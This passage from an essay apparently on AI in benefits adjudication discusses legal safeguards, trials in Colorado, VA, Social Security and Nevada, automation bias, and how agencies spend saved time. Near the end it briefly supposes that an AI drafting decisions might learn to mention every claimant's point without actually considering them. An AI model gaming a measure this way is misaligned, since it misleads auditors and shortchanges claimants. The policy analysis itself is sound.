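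Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally let a machine make important decisions alone, but they must tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if she asks. Decisions that use sensitive data such as health records face stricter limits, so the warehouse worker would have more protection than someone whose claim depended only on earnings. Even with health data, an agency can automate a decision if the law authorises it and there is a substantial public interest. British law has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 1998, provided an official is responsible for the computer.

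Under the 2025 Act, a decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. Ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful. That power may matter more than the safeguards on automated decisions, since an agency could avoid those safeguards by having officials glance at each recommendation if the regulations counted a glance as meaningful involvement.

### Merit staffing in the United States

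US federal law contains no general right to a human decision. In a nonbinding 2022 document, the White House said that people should be able to choose a human alternative to automated systems "where appropriate". In benefits law, the nearest equivalent is merit staffing, the requirement that states use civil servants hired on merit for certain work. Congress has attached this condition to federal money for running unemployment insurance since 1939. The food assistance law also requires that staff hired on merit certify households as eligible.

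Congress was worried about patronage, not machines. It didn't want politicians to give these jobs to their supporters, who might then decide claims to suit the politicians. In 2020 it temporarily relaxed the rules so that unemployment agencies could hire quickly during the pandemic.

Ho and colleagues found that states are unsure how the rules apply to AI. Read literally, the rules might prevent an AI from deciding eligibility alone, because no civil servant would have made the decision. But a civil servant who approved the AI's recommendations might satisfy the rules even if she had barely read the files, because they cover who holds the job rather than how much attention each claim gets.

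Merit staffing therefore doesn't guarantee that a human will think about the warehouse worker's pain, but it gives the official who handles a claim some protection if her superiors would prefer a refusal. Immigration judges lack that protection, and so would an AI whose settings a political appointee could change.

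## Using AI to give human decision-makers more time for hearings

Officials with secure jobs still need time to listen. Albright, a federal judge in Texas, suggests in *Judges On AI* that AI could do administrative work and organise the material for a hearing, leaving judges more time for contested issues. The idea suits benefits agencies at least as well, since a disability judge may have to read 1,000 pages of records for a single hearing. The plan works only if the AI saves time and the agency spends that time on claimants.

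### AI prepares the file and a human hears the claimant

In the simplest design, software collects a claimant's records, removes the duplicates, puts the important pages first and lists what is still in doubt. The judge reads this summary, checks the pages behind it, holds the hearing and decides. The warehouse worker would still have a hearing before a human judge, who might also be better prepared. But a summary can leave out a note that would have prompted a useful question, such as how the worker spends her afternoons, and a judge who relied on the summary might never ask it.

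The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses an AI tool for disability claims, though its claims processors usually decide from the file, without a hearing. According to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, the tool gathers evidence and shows staff which requirements a claim already meets. For example, it can check whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, which can make a claim easier to prove. Officials say the tool never refuses a claim, and that staff can look for evidence it has missed.

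The Colorado trial is a better test of whether this kind of help saves time. Magesh and colleagues had eight adjudicators write follow-up questions for old unemployment claims, with AI help one week and without it the next. Each of 200 claims went to four adjudicators, two with the AI and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

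AI help saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. It sped up some claims that were already quick, but on harder ones the adjudicators spent the time they had saved on editing. They asked slightly more questions with the AI (an average of 4.3, compared with 3.8 without it), and the reviewers rated the drafts no better overall. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful and half thought it saved time, so a staff survey alone would have been misleading.

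Yet the model did fairly well on its own. In 90 comparisons with the questionnaires the agency had sent, the reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions 54 percent of the time and the agency's 31 percent. The sample was small, so this result is only suggestive. The reviewers also preferred questions from adjudicators working without AI in the trial to the old questionnaires, by 56 percent to 26 percent.

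Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the model could beat past practice without helping the people in the trial. The participants may have been more expert than the average adjudicator, since managers helped choose them. They may also have performed better because they had no backlog and the trial software put everything they needed on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching (a Hawthorne effect). If the lack of a backlog was the main reason, the trial is good evidence for giving adjudicators more time, whether or not AI frees up that time.

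The two adjudicators who said the AI often suggested topics they would have missed wrote better questions with it. Reviewers rated the drafts these two wrote without the AI well below their colleagues' drafts, but the difference disappeared when they used it. Two people are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that AI could make treatment more equal even when it saves no time.

The trial also used models that are now outdated. Colorado required claimants' data to stay on its own systems, so the researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A small version of Meta's Llama 3 drafted the questions. Current open-weight models are far more capable, and their drafts would probably need less editing, but a careful adjudicator would still spend time checking them.

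### AI grants clear cases and humans hear the rest

An agency could instead let AI grant claims when the evidence is strong enough and send every other claim to an official. The AI would never refuse a claim, eligible people with simple claims would get their money quickly, and officials would have more time for everyone else. The obvious risk is that the AI might grant claims from people who aren't eligible.

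A less obvious risk is that an official who knows the AI has already granted the clear cases may assume the remaining claimants are probably ineligible. The remaining cases also take longer on average. Suppose 400 of 1,000 claims are simple and take an hour each, and the other 600 take four hours each. Once the AI has granted the simple claims, the official's average rises from 2.8 hours to four. A manager who kept a target based on the old average would be taking time away from the claimants who were supposed to gain it.

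Wisconsin's model for held unemployment payments worked this way, and it released 169,257 of them between December 2020 and June 2021. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that these were 22.5 percent of the holds removed in that period. The state had also hired more than 1,300 extra staff, so officials probably gave AI too much credit for clearing the backlog.

The Social Security Administration has mostly used predictions to decide which cases people look at first. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimated each pending case's chance of success so that staff could start with the cases most likely to succeed. It marked about 10 percent of cases as likely awards, although only 2.5 to 3 percent usually ended in a full award. If that rate held, at least seven in ten of the marked cases would not have ended in a full award. An error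 of that size does limited harm in ordering a queue, where the worst result is that someone waits longer than she should, but it would have made the model useless for granting claims.

In another experiment, the agency grouped similar appeals so that staff could handle the same legal issue several times in a row. The same people still decided the same cases, only in a different order. The experiment was short, but it seemed to reduce both processing time and the number of cases staff had to redo. Of all these uses of AI, this one may carry the least risk for claimants, because the software doesn't assess who should win.

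### AI checks a human's draft

The Social Security Administration's Insight program checks a decision after a judge has made it and a staff writer has drafted it. The program compares the draft with the agency's records and looks for about 30 kinds of quality issue, such as citing a rule for people over fifty when the claimant is forty-six. Staff then decide whether there is a problem. Insight doesn't propose a result, and its screens include a reminder to treat its alerts only as a starting point.

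This design improves the reasons given for decisions and leaves voice and human responsibility unchanged. It suits the errors the agency found when it studied its own decisions. Nearly all were inadvertent, and Glaze and colleagues think they came from shortcuts that usually worked. But Insight can only find faults that show up in the text or the records. If the judge wrongly disbelieved the warehouse worker and the writer explained this properly, the draft would pass. Insight could even make her position worse, because a court that finds a drafting error may send the case back for another hearing, and a refusal without such errors gives her lawyer fewer grounds to challenge it.

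Staff who review appeals have used Insight since late 2017, and hearing offices have used it since late 2018. In the agency's internal studies, using Insight was associated with better work and faster processing. Glaze and colleagues, some of whom helped build these tools, acknowledge that formal evaluation of its effect on accuracy has been limited.

### Nevada's appeals, where AI writes first

Referees at Nevada's unemployment agency, who do the job of administrative law judges, still hold the hearings. An AI system run by Google then reads the transcript and the documents, looks up the law and drafts a ruling for the referee to approve. An official explained in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that the agency had trouble finding enough people with the legal knowledge to hear appeals.

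Nevada officials said an AI tool would cut work on unemployment appeals from an average of three hours to five minutes, according to Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases*. The agency's award entry, Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reported that decisions were taking up to 75 percent less time. But The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the tool was only about to go into use in early 2026, after taking longer than expected to become accurate. The 75 percent figure therefore probably came from tests on old cases.

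The five-minute figure also excludes the referee's review, which the agency expects to take another 10 to 30 minutes. A ruling that used to take three hours would take 15 to 35 minutes, still a large saving. But the agency said some rulings took only 10 minutes without AI, and those would now take longer. The backlog that prompted the project, more than 10,000 appeals in 2024, subsided before the tool arrived.

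In testing, the AI sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, but the agency's director says these faults have been fixed. The contract requires the AI to produce draft rulings that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. That standard measures agreement with officials, and it would allow 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals, leaving the outcome of those 100 appeals dependent on the referees.

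The state has since started using the tool, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, a critical opinion column in The Nevada Independent. There appear to be no public figures on waiting times, errors or how often referees reject a draft. Claimants can't opt out, and the column doubts that all of them will know AI is involved.

Nevada's design protects the claimant's chance to speak to a person, but it weakens the link between that person and the decision. The AI proposes the conclusion, although only the referee saw the witness hesitate. It would help if the referee recorded a provisional result and the main reasons straight after the hearing, before seeing the AI's draft. That might take ten minutes, and it would show the agency how often the draft changed the referee's mind.

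### A disagreement that triggers a hearing

AI could also help decide who gets a hearing. An official and an AI would each decide a claim from the file, without seeing the other's answer. If they agreed, the agency would issue that decision. If they disagreed, the agency would offer a hearing without waiting for the claimant to appeal, which would help people who don't know how to appeal or have given up.

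Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, the official gets 120 wrong and the AI gets 50 wrong, including 30 that both get wrong. They disagree on 110 claims (90 where only the official is wrong and 20 where only the AI is). If the agency holds a hearing for each disagreement, every hearing concerns a claim that one of them got wrong, but the 30 shared mistakes go unnoticed. If the two made mistakes independently, they would share only about six, but they read the same file, so a missing fact is likely to mislead both.

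The warehouse worker could easily be among the 30, since the examiner and the AI would both read that her strength was normal. The design therefore protects accuracy better than voice, because it finds claimants whose files are ambiguous and may miss those who have the most to add but whose files look clear. The worker should still be able to ask for a hearing after a refusal, even if the official and the AI agreed. An AI that could recognise when a file lacked a deciding fact would also help, though the systems tested on Colorado law rarely did so without careful instructions.

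If the official sees the AI's answer before deciding, the official's agreement with it means little. Social Security used predictions of which cases would succeed to order its queue, but hid them from the people deciding the cases to avoid prejudicing their decisions.

### Whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Automation bias is a risk whenever a person checks an AI's work. A fluent draft influences what the reviewer looks for, so she may check whether it is coherent instead of asking what she would have decided. Rejecting the draft also takes longer than approving it, because she must then write a new one. The Nevada column adds that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will seem to be holding up cases. The risk grows as the AI improves, because a reviewer who has approved forty good drafts in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next.

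The Colorado trial found no sign of automation bias. Adjudicators left the AI's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time and almost never threw it out, and reviewers preferred the edited versions to the originals. That is encouraging, but the drafts were lists of questions, which are easy to edit because each question stands alone. With a recommended refusal, the reviewer has to accept or reject a whole argument. The trial also included no planted mistakes to test who would catch them, and the adjudicators were under no pressure to hurry.

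Other work is more worrying. Magesh and colleagues cite a trial in which software engineers with AI help wrote code with more security holes than those without it, but were more confident that their code was secure. They also cite research in which a person working with an AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, especially when people couldn't tell when to trust it.

Staff can also trust software too little, and an agency can lose all the time it hoped to save if they repeat the software's work. Connecticut introduced a program that prepared food assistance renewals and marked the ones staff didn't need to check. Ho and colleagues report that the average time to a decision went up, and officials thought that poorly trained workers had distrusted the program and redone its work. Time to a decision is only a rough measure of staff time, because it also depends on how fast claimants reply.

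An agency can find out which problem it has by planting errors in its reviewers' ordinary work. For example, it could add 200 test files with known errors over a few months, and stop any test decision before it went out. If reviewers caught 150, the agency would know that human review was useful, whereas if they caught 20, it would know that the review was mainly human-washing. It should also plant correct drafts that look odd, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

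Human reviewers cannot catch mistakes in cases that never reach them. U.S. Medicine reports that an old VA tracking system wrongly closed appeals without telling the veterans, and that as many as 90,000 appeals could be reopened. VA says a trained employee decides every disability claim, but that did not help veterans whose appeals the system had already closed.

### What a judge could do with two spare hours

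In this invented example, a judge works 1,500 hours a year on cases and spends five hours on each, one in the hearing and four reading and writing, so she decides 300 cases a year. If AI halves the reading and writing time, each case takes three hours, and she saves 600 hours a year on the same caseload. She could use that time to decide more cases, hold longer hearings, or talk to people who now get no hearing because an examiner refused them on paper. If each of those conversations took 45 minutes, plus another 45 to prepare and record, 600 hours would be enough for 400 of them.

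| Use of the saved time | Cases decided | People heard | Hours spent listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before AI) | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| More cases | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Longer hearings | 300 | 300 | 900 |
| Talking to people who now get no hearing | 300 | 700 | 600 |

Spending the time AI saves on longer hearings would let judges listen more, but it probably wouldn't do the most good. A judge who needs 20 more minutes to understand someone's pain should have them, but few claimants need three hours. While hundreds of thousands of people are waiting for a disability hearing, deciding more cases looks like the best first use of that time, because a respectful hearing can't help someone who dies before it. Glaze and colleagues cite a government finding that nearly 110,000 applicants died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on their appeals.

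Once the queue is short, it seems better to hold conversations at an earlier stage. The warehouse worker could have explained her afternoons within months of applying instead of after two refusals. If that led to a correct grant, it would also save the five hours of a later appeal. A state examiner could hold these conversations as well as a judge could, as long as the examiner had the power to change the result.

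These benefits depend on how long it takes to check the AI's work. If checking takes an extra hour per case, the judge saves one hour instead of two and can decide 375 cases instead of 500. If it takes two hours, she saves no time. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, gave a House subcommittee a similar warning about VA's tools, saying that correcting an AI's mistakes can make employees' jobs harder. He wanted agencies to run pilots first.

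The agency could also use the AI to save money. Deciding the same 300 cases would take only 900 hours, so the agency could manage with 40 percent fewer judges. Claimants would wait and speak for as long as before, and taxpayers would get the whole benefit. That may be a legitimate choice, but an agency that makes it shouldn't describe the AI as a way to give people more attention.

### Where the saved time has gone

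VA has the most impressive figures, with the average time to process a claim falling from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 in spring 2026, and later to 77. It isn't clear how much AI contributed, since the tools were part of a larger modernisation plan. But veterans benefit from waiting about sixty days less, whatever the cause.

Officials and lawmakers disagree about what happened to accuracy. VA told a House committee that its accuracy was above 94 percent, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy replied that only 83.31 percent of claims were accurate. Both figures can be true, because one claim may cover several issues, such as a knee, a back and hearing loss. VA's figure counts each issue separately, while Kennedy's counts a claim as wrong if any issue in it is wrong. If each claim had three issues and errors were independent, 94 percent accuracy on issues would mean that about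 83 percent of claims had no error (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94).

VA prefers to count issues because this shows which kinds go wrong, which is useful for training staff. A veteran cares more about whether the whole claim is right. If the 83.31 percent accuracy rate applied to the three million claims VA processed in fiscal 2025, about 500,000 contained at least one error. Neither figure shows whether AI made decisions more or less accurate. To find out, VA would have to compare similar claims decided with and without the tool.

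Managers at the office that handles Social Security's last internal appeals did something rare by using some of the time they had saved to improve decisions. Performance targets, better training and a reorganised workflow helped raise the number of cases completed per staff member from 94 in fiscal 2009 to 161 in 2017. Glaze and colleagues report that the office then moved about 6 percent of its staff to exploratory data analysis projects, and Insight grew out of that work. Claimants benefited if decisions improved, but they didn't get more time with anyone.

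Nevada's award entry says that AI frees referees to assess witnesses' credibility, but its table of results lists turnaround time, federal deadlines, consistency and data for training. None of these agencies' accounts reports longer hearings or more of them. That isn't surprising, because agencies tend to use saved time to improve what is measured, and lawmakers ask them how many people are waiting and for how long. An agency that wants to give the saved time to claimants would have to reserve it in advance, for example by adding 20 minutes to every hearing slot before raising anyone's caseload.

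### When a judge overrules a more accurate AI

More time for hearings doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose an AI is right in 95 percent of cases and judges are right in 88 percent. If judges overrule the AI whenever they disagree with it, every final decision is their own, and accuracy falls to 88 percent, the same as without the AI.

Where there are only two possible results, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its mistakes that the judge corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly changes. Her review helps only if

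e × c > (1 − e) × w

Take a judge who corrects 60 percent of the AI's mistakes and spoils 2 percent of its correct decisions:

| Out of 1,000 claims | AI wrong in 10% | AI wrong in 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before review | 100 | 30 |
| Mistakes she corrects | 60 | 18 |
| Mistakes she adds | 18 | 19 |
| Mistakes after review | 58 | 31 |

The reviewer removes almost half of the mistakes when she works with the weaker AI, but she does slightly more harm than good with the better one, even though she is equally skilled in both cases. An agency that tested human review once and then upgraded its AI could be relying on a result that no longer holds.

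One answer is to let a judge override the AI only by naming a fact it didn't have, such as the afternoons the warehouse worker spends lying down. The judge could also add that fact to the file and let the AI decide again. The judge would then find the facts and the AI would apply the law, which is probably what each does best. This is harder when the new evidence is testimony, because the worker's account counts as a fact only if the judge believes it, and judges can be wrong about whom to believe. The rule would also need an exception for cases where the AI misread a fact it already had.

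Another answer is to let judges override the AI where the law leaves them a choice, as it may on whether a pay cut is good cause for quitting. The agency could limit the resulting differences between judges by asking them to explain their overrides in writing and sharing the explanations with their colleagues, who could then follow or dispute them.

An agency could also treat refusals differently from grants. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful grant, turning a refusal into a grant is worthwhile whenever the judge is more than 25 percent likely to be right (since 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1). By the same reasoning, she should be more than 75 percent sure before turning a grant into a refusal, and the agency might require a second judge to agree. This rule could reduce total harm even while lowering overall accuracy.

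None of these limits should make claimants prove that the AI was wrong, as the Parole Board once made prisoners do with its own provisional decisions. The agency might do best to let judges override refusals fairly freely, audit a random sample of the overrides, and tell each judge how often her overrides were right. Judges who were usually wrong might become more cautious. The agency would also find a fault in its AI if the audit showed that judges were usually right to override it on one kind of claim.

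Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable. When the agency is about to accuse someone of fraud, there is a strong case for having a human who can refuse to make the accusation, even though that person will sometimes let a guilty claimant go. The agency should measure how often this happens instead of assuming that the hearing causes no errors.

### Measuring voice and respect

Agencies already count days and, less reliably, errors. If they count nothing else, a design that saves time by cutting conversations short will look like a success. Ho and colleagues argue that agencies have a legal duty to evaluate their AI, and the same evaluation could cover how claimants are treated. An agency could record:

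- the share of refused claimants who spoke, before the refusal took effect, to someone with the power to change it;
- how much of each hearing the claimant spent speaking;
- the share of her main points that the written decision answered;
- her own rating, before she knew the result, of whether the official listened and understood;
- how often a hearing changed the result, and how often an audit found that the change was right.

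Measuring how many of the claimant's points a decision answers is probably the most useful approach, because staff would find it hard to improve the score without doing what the measure is meant to encourage. Speaking time is easier to inflate, since a judge could let someone talk for 40 minutes and ignore all of it. To measure answered points, an auditor would read the hearing transcript, list what the claimant said in her favour, and check whether the decision dealt with each point. AI could do a first pass over thousands of transcripts while people checked a sample. If AI also drafted the decisions, it might learn to mention every point without considering any of them, so auditors would have to check that each point was answered and not just mentioned.

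Ratings are more informative if the agency assigns designs at random. It could give half its claimants a judge with an AI-prepared file and the other half an ordinary hearing, then compare people who got the same result. Suppose ratings on a 7-point scale vary by about 1.5 points from person to person, and the agency wants to detect a difference of 0.3, roughly what a hearing added in the John Smith experiments. A common rule of thumb gives 16 × (1.5 ÷ 0.3)², or 400 claimants in each group. If only half of them reply, the agency would have to invite 800 in each group, a small number for hearing offices that close about 42,000 cases a month.

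The agency should set its definitions before the trial starts, since accuracy can depend heavily on what is counted, as VA's two figures show. It should also publish all the results together. Suppose AI-drafted rulings arrived 20 days sooner with the same error rate, but answered only 60 percent of claimants' main points, compared with 80 percent in rulings judges wrote themselves. People could reasonably disagree about whether to keep the AI, but they would know about this tradeoff only if the agency had counted the points answered.
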